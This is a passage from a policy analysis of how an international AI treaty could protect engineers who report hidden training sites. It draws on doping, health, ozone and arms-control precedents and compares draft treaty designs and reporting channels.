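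Nobody knows these publicity rates for China or Russia, and they have probably changed over time. The engineer therefore can't use the four cases to estimate how likely she is to succeed or suffer, and even ten cases wouldn't be enough. The cases only show that certain things are possible, such as a central body overruling the police after the damage is done, or an old tax file becoming a reason for arrest.

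Future cases in Russia will also be less well documented. The most detailed information about Magnitsky comes from the judgment of a court that could demand explanations from the Russian government, and Russia has since left the organisation that court belongs to. If another adviser died in the same way today, there would be no such judgment, and a treaty body that counted documented cases might wrongly conclude that Russia had become safer for insiders.

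## International bodies that sent reports back to the state

International organisations depend on national ones to run tests, answer questions and provide access, and they often send the reports they receive back to the country the reports came from. An engineer who distrusts her own state's offices may therefore be no safer reporting to an international organisation. The best-documented example of reports being sent back comes from Russian sport.

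### Darya Pishchalnikova's email

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules on drugs in Olympic sport, but national agencies and laboratories do most of the testing. In 2012 WADA asked for 67 samples from 56 Russian athletes, and the Moscow laboratory reported them all as negative. In September WADA unexpectedly told the laboratory to send the samples to Lausanne for retesting. The laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, knew that ten of the samples would test positive but had clean urine to replace only eight, according to *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016), which WADA commissioned from the lawyer Richard McLaren.

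One of the other two came from Darya Pishchalnikova, a discus thrower who had just won silver at the London Olympics. Rodchenkov says he replaced her urine with some from an earlier, less dirty sample of hers. The Lausanne laboratory still found a steroid.

Pishchalnikova learned of the result in December and emailed WADA on the 23rd. She said she had taken banned drugs at the direction of Russian sports and anti-doping officials, and that Rodchenkov was swapping samples. She wrote that WADA would see she was right if it retested all the B bottles in Lausanne. Each athlete's urine goes into two bottles, A and B, and at that time the Moscow laboratory couldn't open a B bottle without breaking the cap.

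Anchorage Daily News' *Even with a confession of cheating, the world's doping watchdog did nothing* (2016), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reported that a WADA lawyer called her accusations "relatively precise" and circulated them to three senior officials. WADA did not retest the bottles. The Lausanne laboratory destroyed them in March 2013, although WADA had asked it to keep them. The laboratory blamed a misunderstanding, an explanation that a later independent commission did not believe but could not disprove.

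Accounts differ on how the email got back to Russia. According to the Times, WADA sent it to Russian sports officials. WADA told the Sports Integrity Initiative, a news site, that it had followed protocol by forwarding the email to the IAAF, the world athletics federation, and that the IAAF had passed it to the Russian federation.

Even if WADA's account is right, it doesn't help WADA much. Valentin Balakhnichev, the president of the Russian athletics federation, had also been the IAAF's treasurer since 2011, so once the email reached the IAAF, it was close to the people accused in it. McLaren adds that athletes were paying to have doping cases delayed or covered up, with help from people in both federations. WADA may not have known about the payments in 2012, but it could have checked who the IAAF's treasurer was.

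In April 2013 the Russian federation banned Pishchalnikova for ten years. The ban looks like retaliation, but her positive test could explain it. She had already served a ban for manipulating urine samples in 2008, and under the rules at the time a second serious offence normally meant eight years to life. The same rules allowed a shorter ban for an athlete whose information helped to expose others, but the federation that decided her case was one of the bodies she had accused.

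The Mail on Sunday later alleged that the sports minister, Vitaly Mutko, had threatened her with a life ban unless she withdrew her accusations. The Sports Integrity Initiative thought it odd that she would retract them in exchange for a ten-year ban. Her retraction seems less odd if she was otherwise facing a life ban, but the allegation remains unproven. In 2016 she was living in Russia, and the Times couldn't reach her.

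She was also an easy witness to discredit, because she wrote only after failing a test. Many insiders who come forward will have a similar problem. An engineer who writes to the treaty body a week after a bad performance review may still be telling the truth about the fourth site, and the treaty body would have to check the site to find out.

### Why the agency passed it on

WADA's main defence is that it had no power to investigate. WADA's president, Craig Reedie, told a US senator that the World Anti-Doping Code, the agency's main rulebook, did not include this power until January 2015, according to PBS's *World Anti-Doping Agency leader said he lacked authority to pursue Russia*. The Sports Integrity Initiative replied that the 2009 Code already required WADA to monitor compliance and help with inquiries, and that WADA had looked into the cyclist Lance Armstrong before 2015. WADA had also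 employed an investigator, Jack Robertson, since 2011.

The defence has some merit, because a small agency without explicit powers could reasonably hesitate to investigate a whole country. But WADA could have tested the bottles it had already ordered sent to Switzerland without investigating Russia. A lack of investigative power also does not explain why WADA passed on the accusation with its author's name attached.

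David Howman, then WADA's director-general, told the Times that the idea was to gather information and share it with "those who could actually do something about it". That makes sense if a coach is doping his own athletes and the federation wants to stop him. But if the federation is part of the scheme, the report goes to the people accused in it. If an AI treaty body forwarded every report to the host state's ministry, this would likewise work for unauthorised violations but fail for state-directed ones.

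Another of WADA's Russian sources, Vitaly Stepanov, worked for Russia's own anti-doping agency. He approached WADA officials at the Vancouver Olympics in 2010 and says he then sent about 200 emails, many of which got the reply "Message received". In a statement quoted by the Sports Integrity Initiative, WADA said he had no concrete evidence when he first came forward. WADA advised him in 2014 to contact the Western media, according to The Moscow Times' *WADA Aware of Russian Doping Since 2010 But Took No Action*.

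He and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, went to the German broadcaster ARD. Robertson, frustrated by his own agency, leaked information to the same ARD journalist, according to the Times. ARD showed its documentary on 3 December 2014, and WADA commissioned an independent inquiry within days. The documentary achieved more than four years of private reports had, much as public complaints did more than private ones in the Chinese pollution experiment. The Stepanovs could go public because they were willing to become famous and leave Russia.

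WADA also had reasons not to press Russia. Representatives of governments and the Olympic movement make its decisions, and a scandal can hurt both. Over three years Russia gave WADA $1.14 million on top of its regular contribution, which was $746,000 in 2015. WADA said such donors had never received special treatment, and the Times did not show otherwise. But four months into the inquiry, Reedie emailed an adviser to the Russian sports minister to say that WADA was taking no action critical of Russia's recent anti-doping efforts. A treaty body whose largest members provide most of its funding would also be tempted to reassure them.

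### What the agency changed

WADA's board approved a whistleblower policy in November 2016, and the agency opened an online reporting platform the following March. World Sailing's *WADA launches "Speak Up!"* (2017) explains that a person can supply information as an informant and then stop, or sign an agreement with WADA as a whistleblower to keep cooperating and gain further rights. The informant option would suit the engineer, who may want to describe the fourth site once and not be contacted again.

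The *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* made it a doping offence to discourage people from reporting or to retaliate against those who do, and the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) keeps the rule. A coach who threatens a runner can lose his career in sport, but the rule gives little protection against a state that retaliates through people outside sport, such as tax inspectors or landlords, who have no such career to lose.

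Newer rules also limit who hears about a report. The International Testing Agency, which runs anti-doping programmes for many sports federations, says it may pass reports to other anti-doping bodies that are not the target of the allegations (ITA, 2023). It does not share information that could identify the source unless the source consents or the law requires it.

The second rule would have protected Pishchalnikova better than the first. Her email accused Russian officials, not the IAAF, so an office that read it quickly might have thought it safe to forward to the IAAF. Removing her name would not have been enough, because she described what had happened to her own sample. To hide her identity, WADA would have had to retest a whole batch without saying why.

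WADA is now adopting similar principles for everyone. The *2027 International Standard for Intelligence and Investigations*, which its executive committee approved in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. WADA's *Summary of Major Changes*, published with a draft, says that anti-doping organisations have a duty to protect confidential sources, and lists the risk of exposing a source as a reason not to share information. But during the consultation CCES (2024), Canada's anti-doping body, pointed out that the summary could mean an organisation might have to reveal its source, which the draft article did not clearly say. The rule would do little to protect sources if organisations could be made to name them.

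A more recent dispute shows why sources may stay wary. Twenty-three Chinese swimmers tested positive for a heart drug in 2021. China's anti-doping agency blamed contamination, and WADA accepted this explanation. Someone later leaked the story to the press, and WADA began to investigate the leak. Its head of investigations, Günter Younger, said "We're not chasing the whistleblower", according to The Sports Examiner, but he wanted to know how the leak had happened and what had motivated it. Answering either question would probably bring him close to identifying the source.

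### When the rules require the body to tell the state

WADA chose to forward the email. The World Health Organization (WHO) has less choice, because the International Health Regulations, the treaty on outbreaks of disease, tell it what to do with information that doesn't come from a government. As adopted in 2005, Articles 9 and 10 set out these steps:

1. WHO may take account of a report from any source, such as a doctor, a newspaper or another country, and must assess it by ordinary epidemiological methods.
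2. It must tell the state where the outbreak is supposedly happening, and must try to get that state to verify the report before it acts on it.
3. The state has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request, and must within the same time provide whatever public health information it has.
4. WHO offers to help the state assess the danger. If the state refuses and the risk is large enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries, taking the state's views into account.

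WHO must also make the information available to the treaty's members, and may keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified". A laboratory technician who reported a hidden outbreak would have to rely on WHO to decide that confidentiality was justified in her case. Even if WHO withheld her name, the host state would learn what she had reported.

The procedure had its most important test in Wuhan. On 31 December 2019 WHO's office in China noticed the city health commission's public statement about viral pneumonia, and WHO's monitoring system picked up a report on ProMED, a disease-alert service. On 1 January WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information under Article 10. They replied with details of 44 cases on 3 January, a day or so later than the Regulations allow.

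The first steps therefore worked fairly well. But they began with information published on Wuhan's own website, so WHO had no source to protect and China could not deny the outbreak. Nobody knows how WHO would have handled a private letter from a doctor in Wuhan.

WHO had more trouble getting the rest of the information. In January 2020 it praised China in public while its officials complained in meetings about how little China was telling them, according to recordings the Associated Press later obtained. One official said China was giving WHO data 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. WHO had no right to enter the country without permission and could have lost the access it had by criticizing China publicly. The independent panel that reviewed the pandemic response in 2021 concluded that the International Health Regulations constrained quick action more than they helped it.

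Several Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus's genome in early January, but the authorities did not release it, although other countries needed it to make tests. On 11 January Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, allowed an Australian colleague to publish his team's sequence online. The next day the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification". They did not publicly link the closure to the publication, but the timing could have discouraged others from sharing data.

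A 24-hour deadline for governments to reply would be useful in an AI treaty, but it would also warn the company, or the ministry protecting it, and a data centre's logs could be deleted before the reply was due. This is less of a risk with disease outbreaks, because the virus keeps spreading while the government prepares its reply.

### Ozone: a violation that nobody reported

CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol ended its production worldwide in 2010, apart from small exemptions. In May 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by roughly a quarter since about 2012 and that the extra gas probably came from eastern Asia.

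Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a London campaign group, said that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to its investigators that they used the gas. It was cheap and made good foam. One manufacturer said local officials telephoned him before inspections so he could shut the factory in time.

In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues, also writing in *Nature*, used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the global rise to eastern China. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, which explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei.

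China's environment ministry had already begun a nationwide inspection campaign in 2018. Inspectors found illegal production but seized only about 30 tonnes of CFC-11, a tiny amount compared with what the air measurements implied. Enforcement became harsher, and in 2020 a court in Zhejiang convicted a company and its manager for using CFC-11. Two 2021 papers in *Nature* found that global emissions had already fallen by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their level before the increase.

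This episode is one of the more hopeful precedents for enforcing a treaty. The violation was apparently unauthorised, outsiders proved it existed, and the central government then had the means and a motive to stop it. Chinese officials did most of the enforcement, and no foreign inspector had to search a factory.

The case is discouraging as a test of domestic reporting. Workers, traders, drivers and customers at many companies must have known what was in the barrels. China had environmental hotlines throughout, yet no public account describes a domestic tip that revealed the problem to the treaty's other members. Perhaps some people did report it and local offices did nothing, or perhaps hardly anyone thought an odourless gas was worth reporting. Either way, about five years of silence from many insiders was not proof of compliance.

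The Montreal Protocol's secretariat would probably not have acted quickly on a tip. When it learns of a possible breach, it may ask the government concerned for an explanation, and it normally waits up to three months for an answer. An AI treaty would also lack the distinctive evidence that exposed this breach. CFC-11 drifts to Korea whatever a factory writes in its records, while a training run gives off heat and uses electricity, as many legal data centres do.

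### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

Arms-control treaties usually have each state deal with inspectors through a single office. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to set up a national authority as its point of contact and to make the treaty's prohibitions binding on people and companies in its territory. Under a standard nuclear safeguards agreement, the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks them. This arrangement saves inspectors considerable work and lets them hold the state responsible for errors in the accounts.

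The civil nuclear industry shows that domestic oversight can work in China. IAEA inspectors visit Chinese facilities in cooperation with the China Atomic Energy Authority, and the National Nuclear Safety Administration supervises reactor safety. Neither office is independent of the Communist Party, but both have technically competent staff. A Chinese office for AI declarations could probably reach a similar standard.

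The comparison makes the model look better than it is, though. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows China to have nuclear weapons, and China chose which civil facilities to offer for inspection. Its officials have little reason to deceive inspectors at a power station, because the weapons programme is legal and located elsewhere. Under an AI treaty that limited what China's strongest companies could train, its national authority would have to expose things that the state might badly want to keep.

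Neither the standard safeguards agreement nor the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, protects a person who tells the IAEA about undeclared material. If the agency finds an inconsistency, the protocol requires it to let the state explain before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the access. Even then, the agency may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain. This is fair to a government with an innocent explanation, but, as with the health rules, it means the host state learns the substance of an engineer's report early.

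The chemical treaty has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which can begin within 12 hours of notice and which the inspected state can't refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). But only another member state can request one, so an insider would first have to persuade a foreign government to act on her word. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a failed accusation would be embarrassing and a correct one might lead to accusations in return.

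The secret programmes that Wasil and colleagues examine came to light in other ways. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's undeclared nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors went in afterwards. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated a convention that had no inspectors. No national authority passed on an employee's report in either case, as one would expect, since both were state projects.

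The opposition group announced the sites publicly, which had the unintended benefit of letting the IAEA question Iran about them without revealing a source it had promised to protect. An independent organisation could do the same for an AI engineer by checking her account of a violation and publishing it under its own name. She would then depend on that organisation's security as well as the treaty body's.

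One Russian insider, the chemist Vil Mirzayanov, stayed in the country. In September 1992 he and a colleague, Lev Fedorov, wrote in *Moscow News* that Russia was still developing a new kind of nerve agent while negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov the following month and tried him for revealing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994 after protests at home and abroad. Russian law treated his information as secret even though it concerned exactly what the Chemical Weapons Convention bans. The convention was not yet in force, but it would hardly have helped him, because it does not protect people who reveal violations.

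### Article 33 of the corruption convention

The UN Convention against Corruption does at least mention people who report, but its duty to protect them is weaker than its duties to protect witnesses and to give the public a way to report. Under Article 33, states "shall consider" protecting anyone who reports corruption in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so Russia could comply without passing its whistleblower bill. Under Article 32, states "shall take" appropriate measures, within their means, to protect witnesses. Article 13 requires them to give the public access to anti-corruption bodies, including for anonymous reports where appropriate.

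Article 33 also covers only reports to the "competent authorities", which in practice means the state's own authorities. It would not clearly cover an engineer who reported a corrupt official to the United Nations.

Two other countries, one normally from the same region, review each member's laws to see how it applies the convention, which might have made up for some of this. But they can hardly find that a country breached Article 33 if it considered protection and decided against it. China could also point to its scattered rules on retaliation. A summary of each review is public, but the full report is published only if the reviewed state agrees.

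Firmer wording would be easy to write into an AI treaty, but it is less clear whether China or Russia would sign it. Governments chose the word "consider" in 2003 because many of them did not want a binding duty.

### Emma Reilly and the names given to China

An international office can also reveal names directly. Emma Reilly, a lawyer who worked for the UN human rights office in Geneva, alleges that from 2013 the office told Chinese diplomats which activists on their lists planned to attend the Human Rights Council. The lists included Uyghurs and Tibetans living abroad. Reilly says that Chinese police then pressured the activists' relatives in China and detained some of them.

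In February 2017 the office said that China and other countries regularly asked whether particular people would attend. It said it never confirmed a name until accreditation was formally under way and it was sure there was no obvious security risk. It later said it had ended the practice in 2015, but Reilly says it continued. The UN dismissed her in November 2021 for unauthorised contacts with the press and others outside the organisation. She regards the dismissal as retaliation.

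The two sides agree that the office confirmed some names, but disagree about how long it did so and how much danger it caused. Outsiders can't easily judge the danger, because the people who know most about it have relatives in China. The office's safeguard also seems weak, since a UN official in Geneva can check whether an activist is safe in the building but has little idea whether her mother in Xinjiang is at risk.

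The office may have thought it was revealing very little, since delegates to a public meeting expect to be seen there. A treaty body would hold names that nobody else has, but it could still make a similar mistake if the host state asked whether a certain engineer had been in touch. If its staff truthfully answered "no" for people who had never written and declined to comment on the others, the state could find out who had written by asking about everyone with access to the fourth site.

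## What draft AI treaties propose and how the designs compare

The treaties that govern sport, disease and weapons offer little or no protection to insiders who fear their own state. People drafting AI treaties have tried to offer more. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed whistleblower protections alongside a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of computing. The most detailed text so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose staff believe that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

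### What the MIRI draft would give the engineer

The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared building. The fourth site already breaks the rule on declared buildings and would soon break the ban on large training runs. If it has 4,000 chips as fast as the H100, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, it would pass 10²⁴ operations in about a week. If a petition office took its full 15 days to forward the engineer's letter, the letter would arrive after the limit had been passed, but still in time to stop the model from getting stronger.

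Article X protects anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about a violation to the treaty body or to any member state. It expressly covers reports of undeclared data centres and false declarations, and its protection extends to contractors, officials, suppliers and at-risk relatives. Since the host state is a member, the engineer would have the same rights if she reported at home, although it is unclear whether a letter to a city petition office would count. She could also report to the government of another member state.

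The draft requires members to prevent retaliation, which it defines broadly enough to include dismissal, blacklisting, criminal charges and restrictions on movement. This would close the largest gap in Chinese law, the lack of protection against private employers. Confidentiality agreements could no longer stop a whistleblower from reporting. But an employer or prosecutor who wants to punish her will give some other reason, as Magnitsky's family said the Russian police had done, and the draft has no rule on who must prove that the punishment was for reporting.

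The treaty body would run secure channels that accept anonymous reports, and members would set up domestic channels "interoperable" with them. The draft does not define "interoperable", which could mean that both systems use the same forms and encryption, or that a domestic office must pass every report to the treaty body. Under the first reading, a ministry could meet the requirement without forwarding any reports.

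Another clause, in Article IV, fills part of this gap by requiring a member that discovers a training run above the limits to halt it and report it to the treaty body, however the member learned of it. Neither the Chinese nor the Russian complaint rules contain such a duty. But a ministry that never investigates her letter can claim to have discovered nothing. The clause also covers only training runs, not buildings. Members must update their lists of chip clusters at least every 90 days, so a ministry could shut down the run and add the fourth site to the next list. The earlier omission might then go unnoticed unless someone asked when the chips had arrived.

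The draft also obliges members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel papers and help with transit. Scher and colleagues point to American precedents, including a 1992 law that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. The Soviet government no longer existed to stop those scientists from leaving, whereas the engineer would first have to get past her own state's border guards. An exit ban would violate the agreement, but she would remain stuck in the country while the violation was disputed.

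### A treaty body that may not withhold information

Article X requires the treaty body to protect a whistleblower's identity and reveal it "only when strictly necessary". It also requires the treaty body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If the engineer works in China and reports a state project, the treaty body would therefore have to send her report to the Chinese government. She would be little safer than if she had written to the ministry, despite having taken the risk of contacting foreigners.

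A lawyer could partly reconcile the two clauses. The duty to share covers information relevant to compliance, and her name arguably isn't relevant. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) requires concealing the identity of anonymous sources, and a source who never gave her name has left no name to pass on. But the contents of her report can still identify her, as they would have identified Pishchalnikova to the Russian officials she accused. If 20 people know how the fourth site's network is laid out, a description of it narrows the search to those 20.

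The sharing clause exists because neither government would trust an office that might hide evidence of the other's cheating. The treaty body could satisfy the clause by telling both governments where the site is and what the alleged violation is, while withholding the whistleblower's documents and any detail that only a few people could know. But Beijing would infer from the address alone that somebody had probably talked. It would be better to withhold the address until inspectors were at the gate, but under this draft the treaty body can't send them without asking the governments first.

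Under the clause, a Russian engineer's report would go to Washington and Beijing but not to Moscow, so her own government would learn of it only if one of the other two chose to share it. On this point, the draft protects insiders in Russia better than those in the United States and China, the two countries it was mainly written for.

### Who can block an inspection

An Executive Council governs the agreement. Under Article III, its initial members are the United States and China, and MIRI adds that they may "perhaps ultimately" be the only ones. The council takes all active decisions by consensus, including decisions to carry out a challenge inspection like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each country can therefore block inspections of its own sites.

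The inspections themselves would be strong. The host state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials from another member state could watch it and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the violation was unauthorised, Beijing might well agree to an inspection, since it would expose a company that had also lied to the Chinese government. But it might equally prefer to close the site quietly and vote against the inspection. If the site was a state project, Beijing would have reason to refuse.

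If China refused, Washington would know and could draw its own conclusions. It could also raise a formal concern, which China would have to acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. The draft allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or even bomb a site where they have credible evidence of a dangerous project. The engineer may want inspectors to visit the fourth site, but the possibility of an air strike on a building where her colleagues work could deter her from reporting it.

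The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the treaty, in which Article III creates a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Under Article X, a majority (eight votes if all members take part) can approve an inspection. Russia would have a seat but no veto. This version also lacks the clause on unfiltered sharing, so it avoids both problems on paper. But it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting eight other governments send inspectors into its data centres. Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council as reflecting who has power over AI, and they are probably right that neither country would join without a large say.

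A compromise would be to take away the inspected state's vote. Both governments would dislike this, but with two council members, each could order an inspection of the other. The draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, which would limit harassment.

The ban on retaliation has the same weakness, but more severely. Mistreating a whistleblower counts as a violation, but the penalties apply only once the council has determined that a violation took place. If that also requires consensus, as it seems to, China would have to agree that it had retaliated. The engineer can't bring a complaint either, because only members can raise a dispute, so another member would have to hear of her dismissal and decide that it was worth raising. The penalties range from extra monitoring to sanctions, and none of them would give her back her job or get her out of detention.

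### Routine visits as cover

The MIRI draft largely assumes that a report can reach the treaty body, but Baker and colleagues do not. They point out that ordinary encryption protects a message in transit, but was not designed for someone whose screen is on camera or whose employer can already read what is on her computer. A state could also block or alter what she sends.

One proposal is for a company's employees to meet in person with the treaty body or another state that is checking compliance. The treaty body or that state would physically secure a building near the company's offices, and the company would have to send employees there at regular intervals. All visits would last equally long, so that nobody could identify an employee with something to report by the length of her visit.

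Baker and colleagues describe a computer on which employees could check what their employer had declared, seeing only the claims related to their own work. Representatives of the company and of the treaty body would both be in the room to prevent misuse, but neither could see the screen. An engineer, for example, could read the list of sites whose networks she maintains. If one was missing, she could privately tell the interviewer that the list was incomplete, which would reveal very little about the network. This should make the visits easier for a government to accept, since both sides would agree in advance on what interviewers may ask.

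One proposed safeguard could backfire. It would let the company ask its employees whether an interviewer had pressed them for trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a fair concern, but a manager who may question everybody after a visit can also watch who becomes nervous. It would be safer to have employees make such complaints in writing to a joint office.

The people worth interviewing about an undeclared site include those who build, maintain and guard it, those who supply its chips and electricity, and the staff who handle the invoices. Baker and colleagues accept that large suppliers, some with about 100,000 employees, could send only the most relevant people. Interviewing every researcher at the leading AI companies would be manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000 worldwide. If each attended four half-hour interviews a year, the interviews would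 take 10,000 hours, or about six people's working time. Guarded buildings for the interviews would cost more, but still much less than the chips.

These numbers overstate how well the visits would hide the engineer. Suppose 500 of the company's employees make the visits and 25 of them know about the fourth site. If inspectors turn up there a week after a round of visits, the company can narrow its suspects to those 25. She would still be much safer than if she were the only employee to visit the treaty body. She would also have to wait for her turn, on average about six weeks if everybody goes once a quarter. By then, a run of the size assumed earlier would have used about six times the permitted amount of computing.

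Baker and colleagues note that regular interviews with employees require the host state's consent, though a whistleblower programme can exist without it. The host state would have to let foreigners secure a building on its territory, order private companies to send their staff there, exempt what employees said in the interviews from its secrecy and espionage laws, and keep its security service from monitoring too closely who came and went. China and Russia would find all of this hard to accept, and the United States probably would too.

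A state with a secret project could consent and then leave the project's staff off the visiting list. Baker and colleagues propose checking the list against publications and social media. Interviewers could also test whether a supposed network engineer understood networks, and any visitor who knew the list was false could say so. These methods should work fairly well for our engineer, who also maintains three declared sites and whose absence would be noticeable, but badly for a project staffed by people who had never worked anywhere else.

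Relying on consent does have one advantage over relying on complaint offices. If a government agrees to the visits in the treaty and later stops them, every member will see this, whereas nobody abroad can see whether a petition office opens its letters.

### Working through Chinese institutions

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would have national regulators that are reasonably independent of politics enforce a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. China has no such regulators, because its agencies work under Party leadership and may have to give way when a project matters to the leadership or to a powerful province. If a treaty required independence, China would probably set up an office that was independent in name only.

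Competence and results that outsiders can check would be more realistic demands to make of a domestic reporting office than independence. China's civil nuclear agencies already work this way with international inspectors. For an engineer reporting a violation, competence would mean that the official reading the report could tell a training cluster from a storage depot. The treaty body could check the office's work by visiting sites the office had cleared. If the office kept clearing buildings full of undeclared chips, it would lose credibility, however independent it claimed to be.

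The larger practical problem is that city governments may protect local violators. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and interfering with monitors. Central inspection teams that bypassed local officials made this harder. A reporting channel for AI could work the same way, with reports going straight to one national office that sends investigators from outside the province. The treaty could require every member to name such an office, which would avoid accusing local officials of anything. It could also offer local staff training and equipment, which would let the treaty body see how they work.

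Many Chinese companies have their own Party committees, which could be made to help. A committee's secretary is already inside the company and has superiors in both the Party and the firm. Sending reports to a committee looks risky, though, because its members often include company managers, and it may answer to the same local Party leadership that found the land for the fourth site. It would be better to make the secretary personally answerable for the company's declaration. He would then have a reason to look for a hidden site before anybody else found it, and the engineer would not have to give him her name.

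All of these measures strengthen the central government. If that government is itself responsible for the site, they increase the risk to whoever reported it, because a well-connected national office is better able to work out who wrote a letter. The government's interests may also change. China could comply faithfully while it depends on foreign chips, then lose interest once it can make enough of its own. An office that had protected engineers for years would still have their names. A treaty that relies on such an office should therefore require it to delete the names once it closes a case.

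### Where a report about AI would go today

China's closest equivalent to an AI reporting line is meant for cyberattacks and network failures. The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, translated by China Law Library, took effect on 1 November 2025. They require companies that run networks to report serious incidents to the authorities within one to four hours, depending on the type of network. Individuals are encouraged, but not required, to report major incidents.

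They can do so in six ways, according to Huanqiu (2025): the 12387 hotline, a website, a WeChat mini-program, a WeChat public account, email and fax. The email address and website belong to the national internet emergency centre. This would suit the engineer in some respects, since her report would go first to a central technical office rather than the city. A fax or an email would also reveal less about her than WeChat, where accounts are normally linked to a telephone number.

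But the rules define an incident as something that harms networks, systems or data and has an adverse effect on the country, society or the economy, and a training run that goes smoothly at a hidden site harms no network. Incidents that involve state secrets follow separate guidelines. The rules also contain no promise to keep the name of a person who reports confidential, to answer her or to protect her from retaliation. If she works for a maintenance contractor, its contract must require it to report incidents to the network's owner, which here is the company that hid the site.

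If China joined an AI treaty, it could make 12387 usable for reporting violations by adding undeclared computing to the list of reportable incidents and adopting the confidentiality rules that discipline bodies already have. This would be quicker than creating a new office. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI would be a weaker basis for reporting. They let users complain to the authorities about AI services that break the rules, but they cover only services offered to the public in China, so they would not apply to the model at the fourth site, which nobody outside the company is using.

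In Russia the closest equivalent appears to be the National Coordination Centre for Computer Incidents, which deals mainly with attacks on important infrastructure. The FSB, the domestic security service, set it up in 2018. Its staff would presumably understand what a cluster is, but an engineer who wrote to it would be reporting to the service that also investigates espionage. It is unclear whether any Russian office has a specific duty to take reports about AI. If none does, she could only write to a ministry or prosecutor under the law on appeals.

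### Four designs on the engineer's case

A treaty could connect her to the treaty body in four main ways:

- **Domestic only.** She reports to an office of the host state, which decides whether to tell the treaty body.
- **Domestic first, with a deadline.** She reports at home, and if the office has not dealt with the matter in time, she may go to the treaty body with full legal protection.
- **Automatic copy.** She reports through a domestic system that sends the treaty body a copy at the same moment.
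- **Direct access.** She reports to the treaty body without going through the host state.

The table assumes that she signs her report.

| Design | Who learns her name | Who can stop the report | Who could notice retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic only | The domestic office and anyone it tells | The office or its superiors | The host state |
| Domestic first, with a deadline | The domestic office, then perhaps the treaty body | The host state, if it silences her before the deadline | The host state, and the treaty body once she has written to it |
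| Automatic copy | The domestic office and the treaty body | Whoever controls the software | Both |
| Direct access | The treaty body, and any government it must share with | The host state, if it can block contact | The treaty body, if it stays in touch with her |

If the company hid the site from the central government, a purely domestic channel may get the site closed without the treaty body ever hearing of it. In the earlier estimate based on J. Prefecture, though, only about one report in ten reached Beijing.

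A deadline improves on this because the ministry knows the breach will become known anyway. It can close the site and report the breach itself, which looks much better than having the treaty body ask about it. The deadline has to be short, because a 30-day limit would allow a run of about four times the permitted size at the fourth site, and a Chinese petition office could take half of that time just to forward the letter. The five days that the MIRI draft gives governments to answer each other would be a better model.

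Automatically copying reports to the treaty body works best for violations that the national government did not authorise. A Chinese city could still ignore a whistleblower's report, but the treaty body would have its own copy and would ask Beijing what had happened. Beijing might welcome this, since it would learn that the city had ignored a report. The city could learn the whistleblower's name, though, and pass it to the company. The system could prevent this by encrypting the name so that only the treaty body could read it, and by passing the domestic office's questions back to the whistleblower. Russia would have to exempt such a system from its rule that people who write to the authorities electronically must confirm their identity.

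The host state could also cheat by running software that inspects reports before copying them. The treaty body could test for this by having volunteers in the country submit trial reports, much as the researchers in China posted invented requests for welfare. If volunteers submitted 20 reports and all arrived, the treaty body could be 95 per cent confident that the system forwards at least 86 per cent of similar reports. The forwarding rate determines how much the treaty body can infer from receiving no reports. But trial reports would probably describe imaginary violations by companies, so a government hiding its own project could let them all through and still block a report about that project.

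If the company hid the site, direct access would also work, but it would leave out a government that might have helped. The treaty body could fix this by telling the central government about the site without revealing how it had learned of it. It would first have to make sure that the central government was not involved, and the doping and health precedents show that this is easy to get wrong.

If the ministry itself left the site off the list, a domestic channel only exposes the engineer who reports it. A deadline makes this slightly worse, because the ministry also knows when she becomes free to write to the treaty body and can have her questioned the day before. With an automatic copy, the report may get out, but the ministry can read it at the same time. The other members would learn of the violation, and she would be punished for reporting it. Engineers would soon understand this and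 stop using the system for anything they suspected was a state project.

Only direct access could get the report out without the ministry knowing who made it. For that to happen, the host state must have agreed to something like the routine visits, and the engineer must be among the visitors. The treaty body must also be allowed to keep what she says from the host state. The MIRI draft, read literally, forbids this if she works in China. Even then, China can still refuse the inspection.

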